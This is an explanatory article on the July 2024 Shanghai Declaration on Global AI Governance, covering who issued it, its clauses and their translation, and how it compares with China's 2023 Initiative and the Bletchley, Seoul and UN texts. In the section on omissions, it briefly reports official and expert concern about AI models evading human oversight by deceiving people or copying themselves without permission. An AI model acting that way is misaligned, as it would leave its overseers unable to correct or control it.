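# The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (July 2024)

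## What is the Shanghai Declaration, and who issued it?

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a short, non-binding statement on artificial intelligence (AI), released in Shanghai on 4 July 2024 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). The annual conference had added a diplomatic meeting that year, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The declaration is about a thousand words long in English and has five parts, on AI development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. The text uses "we" throughout without identifying who that is. The English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has no signatures or list of countries. Its authorship has to be inferred from the circumstances of its release and from how Chinese officials and state media have since described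 it.

### The conference and its hosts

WAIC has met in Shanghai every year since 2018. It combines speeches and expert forums with a large trade exhibition, and Chinese central government bodies host it together with the city. *WAIC 2024* (2024), an account by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), lists eight Chinese national bodies as hosts that year, alongside Shanghai's city government: the foreign ministry; the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency); the ministries of education, of science and technology, and of industry and information technology; the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the internet regulator); the China Association for Science and Technology; and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Shanghai Municipal Government's announcement, *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), put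 the number of national bodies at nine without naming them.

The first six conferences dealt mainly with technology and industry. Wen Hui Bao (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, wrote the day after the closing ceremony that they had kept to the theme of development, and that the 2024 conference was the first to use the label "AI governance" openly. The High-Level Meeting was the main reason for the new label. At a press briefing on 20 June, Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry described the meeting's centrepiece as a forum, chaired by the Ministry of Science and Technology, where government officials and heads of international organisations would present their policies.

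The rest of the programme also shifted, though less than the new title might suggest. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counted 15 forums on safety and governance out of 107 in 2024, up from 10 out of 133 the year before (*AI Safety in China*, 2025). Their share rose from about one in thirteen to one in seven, but most of WAIC remained a technology and business event.

The conference's opening speakers have become more senior. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the 2024 conference and was the first official of that seniority to attend, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Li returned in 2025. President Xi Jinping gave the opening address in July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting on Global AI* (2026), and the event still included the High-Level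 Meeting.

### The opening on 4 July 2024

Li's speech came first. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI* (2024), begins with a letter Xi sent to the first WAIC in 2018. It then describes what China had already done abroad, including launching its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and proposing a resolution on AI capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use AI), which the UN General Assembly passed three days before the speech. Li then made three proposals.

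- Countries should cooperate on innovation. Li asked for joint research, cross-border flows of data, free trade in equipment, and stable industrial and supply chains. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the words on equipment and supply chains are hard to read without that in mind.
- Countries should make development inclusive. They should help developing countries build capacity, and offer cheap and simple AI services to small businesses and the general public.
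- Countries should coordinate their governance of AI. Li wanted development strategies, rules and technical standards brought closer together, and an international mechanism in which every country could take part, so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable".

The same three headings came back a year later as the stated aims of the international AI organisation that Li proposed at WAIC 2025.

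Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released the declaration at the same ceremony, just after the premier had spoken. The Party secretary is the most senior official in a Chinese city, above the mayor, and Chen also sits on the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leading body. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reported that Chen presented the text as a commitment to the healthy, orderly and safe development of AI, and hoped for a positive response from governments, scientists and industry. Concordia AI (2024), whose staff attended, also reported that Chen announced it.

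The same day, Gerd Müller, the director general of UNIDO, and Jin Zhuanglong, China's minister of industry and information technology, opened a centre of excellence in Shanghai for UNIDO's Global Alliance on AI for Industry and Manufacturing, a network that began at the previous year's WAIC. Müller said that the gap in AI between rich and poor countries was widening, and that the centre would give developing countries access to good practice in AI and to China's experience in manufacturing. UNIDO named the Chinese ministry and the city government as its partners in the centre. It mentioned the declaration only to report its official release, and claimed no part in it.

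Attendance figures for the event vary because they count different things. The foreign ministry counted about 1,000 people at the opening ceremony, including Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Court, and Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank. A press release from Donghao Lansheng, which handled the conference's publicity, gave 1,300 "global leaders" from more than 50 countries and regions for the whole conference; Barchart published it as *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) put ordinary visitors at over 300,000 by 2 p.m. on 6 July, nearly double the previous year's number. People's Daily Online's *2024 World AI Conference* (2024) gave more than 200,000, without explaining the lower number. All these figures come from the organisers or state media.

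Reports also differ on the closing date. Before the event, the city announced dates of 4 to 7 July, while People's Daily and the organisers' release described three days ending on 6 July. According to the municipal government's closing report, the closing ceremony took place on 6 July but the event ran until 7 July, presumably so that the exhibition could stay open another day.

### The ministerial roundtable

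Ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries and leaders of international organisations held a closed discussion of AI governance, the first that WAIC had hosted. This discussion is the least documented part of the programme. According to the organisers' closing release, the participants exchanged views on AI development, safety and governance, said they were willing to cooperate, and aimed to build an "open, fair, and effective" governance mechanism. That phrase is standard in Chinese documents on the subject, so it may reflect the host's wording more than the ministers'.

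Concordia AI adds that the roundtable discussed "AI safety bottom lines". In Chinese policy language, a bottom line is a limit that nobody may cross, much like the "red lines" in Western debates about AI. Neither account says which limits the ministers had in mind or whether they agreed on any. Neither lists the countries or mentions a joint communiqué.

China's own position that week is clearer. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) reported that the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke at the main forum on AI governance against monopolies on AI resources, rules dictated by one side, and exclusive alliances. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, stressed that AI must always remain under human oversight.

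Nothing on record connects the declaration to the roundtable, although the two belong to the same event and share much of their vocabulary. Concordia AI attributes the roundtable to China and the declaration to the conference, and the closing release describes the ministers' talks without mentioning the declaration. Chen released the text at the opening ceremony, before the forums began. The timing alone proves little, because diplomats often settle the wording of a statement weeks before the meeting that announces it. But such work usually leaves a record, such as a list of participating states, and there is none here.

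### Whose text is it?

Chinese official sources describe who issued the declaration in different ways. The foreign ministry's summary of the opening ceremony says "the conference" issued it. Xinhua's *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024), on the central government's website, says it was issued "at the conference", without specifying by whom.

Other reports credit the city of Shanghai with releasing the declaration. China Daily wrote in its report on the opening that "the city also released" it, and the central government's website reprinted the report with that wording unchanged. *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024), an article for the business news service Yicai, also says that Shanghai released "its" declaration.

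State media also treated the text as a statement of national policy. Xinhua reported on 6 July that China had "underscored" ethical and responsible AI development in the declaration. *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), an article for the Shanghai news site Shine, described the text as representing China's stance on AI.

These descriptions are compatible because WAIC is an event hosted by Chinese ministries, two national science bodies and the Shanghai government. It has no member states that could vote on a text. When the foreign ministry writes that the conference issued a declaration, the institutions issuing it are Chinese.

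The clearest evidence that China did not negotiate the declaration with other governments is a paper titled "Contribution by China" (China, 2025), which it sent to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development for a meeting in Geneva in November 2025. The paper contains the full declaration in Chinese and English, alongside the 2023 Initiative and other Chinese policy documents. The introductory line still names the conference as the issuer, but if China had negotiated the text with thirty other governments, it would probably have mentioned them when submitting it as its own contribution.

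However, the English version uses the phrase "we agree" seven times, which in a diplomatic document normally means that several parties have reached an agreement. The Chinese version gives much less support to that reading. In four of the seven places it uses the verb *yuan* (愿), "to be willing to", so "we agree to establish mechanisms" is closer to "we are willing to establish mechanisms". In the other three it has neither a "we" nor a verb of agreeing, only the action (strengthen regulation, promote ethical guidelines, protect data). Since a single government can be willing to do something, the implication that several parties agreed seems to come from the translation.

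The declaration ends by looking forward to "positive responses from governments", as well as from scientists, industry and others, and Chen repeated the line at the ceremony. This also suggests that governments were not part of the "we", since there would be little reason to ask them for a response if they had already joined.

There is no known record of other states drafting, negotiating or endorsing the text. The published report of the June briefing describes forums, exhibits and guests but mentions no document for governments to work on, although Sun said there that China favours consensus through negotiation. The foreign ministry's announcement two days before the opening, reported in Xinhua's *Li to attend World AI Conference, global AI governance meetings* (2024), doesn't mention one either. The closest available account of the drafting history is *China shows deep learning in shaping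 global AI governance* (2024) by Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai explains that the declaration was meant to extend and carry out the principles of the 2023 Initiative, which places its origin in Chinese policy rather than in talks with other countries.

Any claims of foreign support are vague. Xinhua wrote that WAIC attendees from across the world had "widely endorsed" China's proposal for AI governance, but it named no government that had done so. The only foreign official it quoted, Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai, talked about the gap between the Global South (the developing countries as a group) and the developed world, and about plans to visit Chinese AI institutions. By contrast, more than 140 countries co-sponsored the UN resolution of 1 July. In its long commentary on the conference, People's Daily gave that resolution three paragraphs and did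 not mention the declaration.

China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) says the event "adopted" the declaration. In diplomacy, adopting a text means approving it by a vote or by consensus, but the newspaper mentioned no vote and no states. Its other report that day said the city released the text, so "adopted" was probably used loosely. "Issued" is the accurate word. The declaration is best understood as a Chinese government position that the conference's hosts published in the conference's name. It is not known which ministry or office wrote it.

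### What a non-binding declaration can do

Unlike a treaty, which creates legal duties for the states that consent to it, a non-binding declaration creates none, so no court can enforce it. It can still put a position on record and supply wording for later agreements, and critics can quote it when those who issued it act otherwise.

The last of these effects is weaker because nobody signed the Shanghai text, so no foreign government can be reproached for failing to keep it. China can be, but the commitments are loose. The declaration assigns no task to any particular office, sets no deadline and provides no money. Concordia AI raised a similar doubt about the longer Global AI Governance Action Plan that WAIC released in 2025. It considered the plan's practical effect uncertain because the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and because no government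 body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

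## What does the declaration say?

The declaration begins with a two-paragraph preamble, written as a "we" that it doesn't identify. The preamble describes AI as leading a scientific and technological revolution, acknowledges "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", and calls for AI to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair as its use spreads. Five numbered parts follow. The part on development has seven paragraphs and about a third of the declaration's words, and the part on safety has five paragraphs and about a quarter. The part on governance has three paragraphs, and those on public participation and social well-being have two short paragraphs each.

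### Development

Most of this part covers scientific and industrial cooperation. The Shanghai Declaration contains a commitment to promote AI research for fields from healthcare and farming to culture and ecology. It aims to bring AI into industry, starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining, to share the relevant technologies and standards, and to train more specialists. It also contains a promise to monitor and mitigate AI's effect on employment, the only economic harm it mentions.

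Other clauses are more political, including a promise to "avoid technical barriers", which appears alongside technology transfer and a fair distribution of AI infrastructure. In trade law, technical barriers are product standards and testing rules that keep foreign goods out. The Chinese term, *jishu bilei* (技术壁垒), is broader and can also mean barriers to technology as such. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) quoted the clause in a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* ("Moving together towards a better intelligent future"). The quotation comes just after they condemn technological monopolies, unilateral sanctions and the "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a small set of critical technologies. In this context the clause is an objection to American chip restrictions, although it names no country.

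The Shanghai Declaration supports a "free and orderly" flow of data "in accordance with the law", which leaves room for the limits that China and many other states place on data exports. It also opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", a phrase with no settled technical meaning. The phrase could refer to training on data that under-represents some groups or languages, so that a system works badly for them, or to denying certain countries access to data and the systems trained on it.

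The surrounding text favours the reading about countries. The same sentence deals with data flows and shared datasets, and three paragraphs later the declaration calls for equal rules "for all countries" without discrimination. Premier Li Qiang used the word in the same way that day when he proposed an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the speech, *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024).

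The last two paragraphs of this part are about states. The declaration says all countries should have "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" in developing and using AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also told the conference that every nation has this right whatever its "size, power, wealth, or social structure", Xinhua reported.

The Shanghai Declaration then affirms each country's right to "independent development". It calls for countries to write AI strategies and laws that suit their own "national conditions", and to respect each other's economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions, and values when they cooperate. Under this principle, developing countries can choose their own rules without copying those of the EU or the United States. The Chinese government can also cite it to reject foreign criticism of its own AI rules, which include political censorship.

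The same sentence calls for compliance with the laws of countries that receive AI goods and services. A short report by TechNode, a technology news site, highlighted this clause as a demand on companies, though the official English text doesn't mention companies. Under the clause, a Chinese developer selling in Europe would have to follow European law, and an American developer selling in China would have to follow Chinese rules on content. Companies already have these duties under ordinary law, so the clause adds little in practice, but it is useful to China as a stated principle of AI governance.

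### Safety

The Shanghai Declaration begins its safety part by attaching importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection". It agrees to promote data protection rules and to make different countries' policies compatible.

The second paragraph is about regulation. It supports AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace, which would let an inspector follow a failure back to its source. The declaration encourages countries to pass laws and to set up both ethics reviews of scientific and technological work and testing with stricter requirements for riskier systems. It also encourages industry to write its own, more flexible norms.

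Experts at the same conference had doubts about these methods. At Concordia AI's forum on frontier AI safety on 5 July, specialists in testing agreed that existing safety evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc. Zhang Linghan, a law professor and member of the UN's advisory body on AI, pointed out the limits of governing by risk level and said that China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy instead. The clause on risk levels therefore does not simply describe Chinese practice.

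In this part, the declaration commits to using AI technologies to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". Grammatically, this is a condition on using AI as a tool of governance, not a general rule that people must remain in charge of AI systems. Li had been firmer at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where he described human control over AI as a red line, as Concordia AI noted in its review of that year.

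The other three paragraphs are mainly about misuse. The declaration pledges to strengthen cybersecurity, prevent hacking and malware, and combat the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation. It also pledges joint efforts to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, and to fight the theft and illegal collection of personal information. The last commitment is to promote ethical guidelines with "broad international consensus".

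### One Chinese word for safety and security

The English version of the declaration uses "AI safety" in the heading of its second part, but "data security" and "cybersecurity" in the paragraphs below. In Chinese, all three terms contain *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between the two. English-language writing on AI often uses "safety" for concerns about accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for concerns about attackers.

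Official translations of *anquan* are also inconsistent. The Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. The ministry's official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, translates this as "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese text also lists four qualities, including *anquan*, that reappear in the declaration's preamble, where the English for *anquan* is "safety".

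The word *anquan* can also cover political stability. It appears twice in the full Chinese title of a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Translators for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rendered it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". According to their introduction, the standard deals mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and describes key parts of the Chinese state's approach as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

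This breadth matters mainly for the clause on public opinion and disinformation, since most governments would read the clauses on hacking and stolen data in the same way. The Shanghai Declaration promises action within "international and domestic legal frameworks", and Chinese domestic law restricts much political speech. Beijing could therefore apply the clause to dissent, even if another government signed up to it with election deepfakes in mind.

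### Governance, participation and well-being

The first paragraph of the governance part contains most of its political content. There, the Shanghai Declaration calls for a global mechanism for AI governance, with the United Nations as the "main channel". It also calls for more cooperation between rich and developing countries and among developing countries, and for a stronger voice for the developing world.

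Calling the UN the "main channel" is partly a response to meetings other governments had organised. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union joined a statement at a summit in Britain, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Only ten countries, not including China, and the EU backed the leaders' statement from the next summit, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). By contrast, every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly. "Main" still leaves room for other organisations, and the Shanghai Declaration doesn't specify whether its proposed global mechanism would belong to the UN.

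The rest of the part is more administrative. It includes an agreement to share policies and practices on testing, certification and regulation with international organisations and professional institutes, and to strengthen accountability for the use of AI. The declaration also encourages companies, research institutes, social organisations and individuals to play their "due roles", but does not describe them.

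The part on participation is unexpectedly specific in proposing public consultations and social surveys to "include the public in decision-making on AI". The declaration does not oblige governments to act on the results. The other paragraph is about teaching people digital skills and raising awareness of AI safety.

The final part covers the use of AI in healthcare and education, which also appear in the first part. Its main additions are elderly care and sustainable development, including energy management and biodiversity.

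### How firm are the commitments?

The verbs in the English text range from "decide" to "encourage", and they don't all bind the authors to do something themselves.

| Verb | Example | Could anyone check it later? |
|---|---|---|
| "resolve", "decide" | Strengthen AI-related cybersecurity; jointly combat disinformation | Only loosely, since there is no target |
| "will" | Establish cooperation platforms for technology transfer | Yes: a platform exists or it does not |
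| "agree" | Establish public consultations and surveys on AI | Yes, by looking for consultations and surveys |
| "are committed to" | Train more AI professionals | Partly: the numbers are countable, but there is no baseline |
| "encourage" | Countries should set up risk-level testing and ethics review | Yes, but those countries have promised nothing |
| "call upon" | All countries should ensure equal rights and equal rules | No, because the text has no definition of either |

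The declaration uses its firmest verbs, "resolve" and "decide", for hacking and disinformation. It uses only "encourage" for the regulatory measures that would restrict AI developers most directly, such as testing by risk level. The easiest promises to check are those to create platforms, cooperation mechanisms between industries, or consultations. Even these are hard to break because they have no deadline, so a platform founded ten years later would still fulfill the promise.

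The Chinese wording supports "will" no more than it supports "agree", so the choice between them does not carry much weight. In the passage that Yu and colleagues quoted, the Chinese for "we will establish cooperation platforms" is "establish cooperation platforms" (建立合作平台). The Chinese also has no verb for "call for" where the English calls for greater representation of developing countries.

The declaration sets no date for a review or another meeting. Participants at the earlier Bletchley summit planned to meet again in 2024, and the leaders at the Seoul summit that followed looked forward to a third summit in France.

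### What the text leaves out

The declaration omits five subjects common in international debates about AI risk: frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), loss of human control as a named risk, biological and chemical weapons, military use, and human rights. The Bletchley and Seoul texts are useful comparisons because they date from the preceding eight months. There are two Seoul texts, the leaders' declaration of 21 May 2024 and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued a day later by 27 countries and the EU, again without China.

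| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Yes, with a definition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes, as "issues of control" | No | Yes, as evading human oversight | No |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Only as risks in biotechnology | No | Yes, both | No |
| Military use | No | No | No | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

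The contrast with Bletchley is the most telling, because China joined that statement. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and raises the concern that such models might not follow human intent. The ministers in Seoul were more specific, considering models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

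The Shanghai Declaration does not mention AI models. It twice lists "controllability" as a desirable quality but does not describe how control might fail. Its clause on terrorists using AI for "illegal activities" is broad enough to cover making a pathogen, but the declaration does not single out that danger.

Chinese experts were discussing these risks openly that week. At Concordia AI's forum, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin listed loss of control and existential risks from artificial general intelligence among the main concerns. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government, referred to the Bletchley Declaration in remarks opening the forum. Even the Xinhua commentary that praised the Shanghai text quoted Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, on a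 possible conflict between silicon-based and carbon-based life.

The drafters almost certainly knew about the issue, but no record explains why they left it out. They may have wanted a text that would appeal to countries with no frontier models, for which access to the technology is a more immediate problem. A few weeks later, Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement. Later Chinese documents partly addressed the issue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported a framework with substantial coverage of frontier risks, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a standards roadmap.

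The declaration doesn't mention military use, but this omission is less distinctive because none of the other three texts covers it either. China's 2023 Initiative, however, had urged countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible with military AI, and the declaration contains no similar appeal.

The Shanghai Declaration uses the words "right" and "rights" once each, both times referring to the rights of countries. It protects individuals' privacy and personal information but gives them no general claim against a state that uses AI to watch or censor them. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments also accepted that national approaches to regulation could differ, but they affirmed human rights and fundamental freedoms. The leaders at Seoul added "democratic values", which would have been difficult for China to accept.

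### Does development come before safety?

Lu Chuanying, an internet governance specialist at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, told Jin and Qian that the declaration put the development of the AI industry before security, and that this was rare among existing AI initiatives.

If "before" refers only to the order of the text, the Bletchley Declaration is a counterexample. It begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and its main discussion of risks starts in the third paragraph. Lu's claim fits the balance of the content better. Most of the Bletchley text is about risk, and both items on its agenda for further work concern the safety of frontier AI. In Seoul, safety came first in the standard list of aims, and the ministers' statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The Shanghai Declaration has seven paragraphs on development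 and five on safety.

These comparisons make Lu's claim easy to support, however, because both texts came from a series of meetings that began as the AI Safety Summit. Other international texts had given development a prominent place, including a recent UN resolution, welcomed by the Seoul leaders, whose title begins "Seizing the opportunities". Placing development first also doesn't necessarily make safety less important. The preamble states the aim of promoting AI "while ensuring" its safety, and no part of the declaration sets out which should take priority when the two conflict.

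## How does it relate to China's 2023 Initiative and the UN resolution?

The declaration takes much of its wording from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published less than nine months earlier. Its connection to the UN resolution of 1 July 2024 is weaker. China proposed that resolution, and Chinese officials promoted both texts in Shanghai that week, but there is no record of anyone drafting the two together.

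### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the 2023 Initiative on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). He did so in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Many of these countries are developing ones, and the Initiative calls for developing countries to have equal rights to AI and more say in its governance.

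Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists it under several agenda items, including sustainable development, information security, biological weapons and cybercrime. A government can circulate a document this way without anyone else's agreement, so the letter put the Initiative on the UN's record without any endorsement.

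The English text of the 2023 Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs contains eleven proposals. Its main principles are that development and security deserve equal weight, that AI should stay under human control, and that countries should respect each other's sovereignty and settle the rules by consensus. The Initiative also states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu used nearly the same words in Shanghai.

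The Initiative also uses "we" throughout, although a single government issued it. The declaration's unidentified "we" may therefore be a Chinese drafting habit rather than a sign of other participants.

### What the declaration kept and dropped

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by risk level | Promote such a system, with "tiered and category-based management" | Encourage countries to set one up in light of "national conditions" | Kept, but softened |
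| Using AI to prevent AI risks | Encourage it | "We will" do it, under human decision-making and supervision | Kept, with a condition added |
| Developing countries | Increase their "representation and voice"; give them assistance | Increase their "representation and voice" | Kept, without the assistance |
| Sovereignty | Respect it; obey local laws; do not use AI to interfere in other countries | Obey local laws; respect local systems, traditions and values | Softened: "sovereignty" does not appear |
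| Exclusive blocs | Oppose them, along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | "Avoid technical barriers" | Mostly dropped |
| Open source | Make AI available "under open-source terms" | A "spirit of openness" and exchanges on research resources | Dropped |
| Military use | All countries, especially major ones, should be prudent and responsible | Nothing | Dropped |
| International body | Support UN discussions on an "institution" | Advocate a global "mechanism", with the UN as "main channel" | Changed |

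The declaration matches the Initiative most closely in its clauses on regulation. Both call for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Both also use the word "agile", but the Initiative proposes "agile governance", whereas the declaration asks for agile "self-discipline norms" written by industry.

The declaration is weaker on human control than the table suggests. In the Initiative, China asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The declaration omits this general rule, although the science minister repeated it at the conference.

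The Initiative also has a clause against bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender in data collection and algorithm design. The declaration has nothing so specific, but its puzzling opposition to "discriminatory and exclusive data training" may come from this clause. If so, the phrase could be partly about groups that the data under-represents, even though the surrounding text is about countries.

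China still held the positions on blocs and military AI that the declaration leaves out. Ma repeated the position on blocs in Shanghai that week, and a separate position paper covered military AI. Cai lists that paper among the documents that fill in the details of China's approach. The drafters may have wanted a milder text that foreign companies and scientists could welcome, and left the sharper points to speeches and other papers. That explanation works less well for open source, which was not especially divisive. Three days before the declaration, the General Assembly had noted the benefits and risks of open source in the resolution that China proposed.

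Most of the declaration's additions to the Initiative are practical. It covers employment, cross-border data flows, shared datasets, the training of specialists, public consultations and elderly care, none of which the Initiative mentions.

### An institution or a mechanism?

In the Initiative's last proposal, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The declaration advocates only "an AI governance mechanism of a global scope".

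An international institution normally has members, staff and a budget, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A mechanism could be an institution, but it could also be a regular meeting, a reporting procedure or a panel of experts. The Initiative's English text uses "governing mechanisms" near the beginning and "institution" at the end, so its translators did not treat the two words as interchangeable.

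The Initiative supported only discussions about an institution, while the declaration advocates establishing a mechanism. A mechanism is a vaguer goal than an institution, but the commitment to it is firmer, so the change isn't simply a retreat. The UN's role is also less certain, because the Initiative places the discussions within the UN and the declaration doesn't specify where the mechanism would belong.

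Li Qiang also used the word "mechanism" in his speech that day, and the summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not assign his "international mechanism" to the UN either. The declaration's wording was therefore probably deliberate, although no official has explained it. The word left China several options, including the new intergovernmental organisation that Li proposed a year later. That proposal doesn't prove that China already had such a body in mind in July 2024.

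### Does the declaration refine and implement the Initiative?

The law firm Akin Gump described the declaration as "a further refinement and implementation" of the Initiative, and Cai made nearly the same claim. The foreign ministry's claim was narrower. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the AI conference "an important measure" for implementing the Initiative, and separately described the declaration as a series of proposals that contributed to an international framework for AI governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 5, 2024*, 2024).

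The declaration refines some parts of the Initiative. The Initiative's general call to share AI knowledge became clauses on datasets, data flows and technology transfer, and its principle of wide participation became public consultations and surveys. But the declaration either omits the Initiative's clauses on military AI, open source and exclusive blocs or reduces them to a few words.

The declaration is more accurately described as a partial restatement of the Initiative than as an implementation of it, with more detail on economic development and less on disputes between states. Implementing the proposal on developing countries, for example, would require giving those countries seats, votes, money or training. The declaration repeats the aim in almost the same words but arranges none of these.

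The Initiative also continued to rank above the Declaration. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), Sun Xiaobo described China as implementing the Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan.

### The capacity-building resolution

UN member states negotiated the capacity-building resolution, so it has a different standing from the declaration. The draft that the UN General Assembly printed on 25 June 2024 lists China and 27 other sponsors. Half of the 28 were African, and none was Western. According to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), China held four rounds of consultations with member states, and also bilateral talks. Most of this negotiation probably happened before 25 June, because the wording did not change afterwards.

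The Assembly, which has 193 members, adopted the resolution on 1 July without a vote, as no member insisted on one. By then more than 140 countries, including the United States, had co-sponsored it. Xinhua's figure of over 140 countries "saying yes" is the number of co-sponsors. The resolution, like the declaration, is not binding, and Bloomberg (2024) called it largely symbolic.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has fifteen operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly sets out what it wants done. These are the most important:

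- Paragraph 1 resolves to bridge the AI divide and other digital divides "between and within countries", and to increase cooperation on capacity-building.
- Paragraph 2 encourages states to include capacity-building in their national plans. It also encourages more financing and technical assistance for developing countries.
- Paragraph 5 lists forms of help, such as training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". Under that condition, the owners of a technology can refuse to share it.
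- Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".
- Paragraph 7 encourages states to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI, to take account of many languages in training data, and to counteract algorithmic bias.
- Paragraph 12 supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation.
- Paragraph 15 asks the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity, with recommendations.

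Chinese officials described paragraph 12 more broadly than its wording allows. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the resolution supports the UN "in playing a central role", without adding that the role concerns development cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024*, 2024). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The declaration named the UN as the main channel for governing AI, which went beyond what the UN's members had agreed three days earlier.

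Xinhua also wrote that the resolution "fully embodies" the core principles of the 2023 Initiative. This is true of equal opportunities and attention to developing countries, but the resolution does not explicitly repeat the Initiative's objections to exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures. The nearest passage is a preamble paragraph noting with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder the development of AI. The United States can co-sponsor this wording without admitting any violation, even though China can apply it to American sanctions.

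### The American resolution of March 2024

China's resolution reaffirms the first UN resolution on AI, the General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States led that resolution, numbered 78/265, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was not among the 55 sponsors on the printed draft but joined later, and the final number was 123. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia initially sponsored both the American and Chinese drafts, though the United States later co-sponsored China's resolution too.

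The American resolution covers far more areas of AI regulation. It encourages pre-release testing, ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and misuse, labels for AI-generated content, and human oversight of automated decisions. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Fu called the two resolutions complementary and the American one "more general". They share some wording, including the promise to bridge digital divides, and both exclude military AI.

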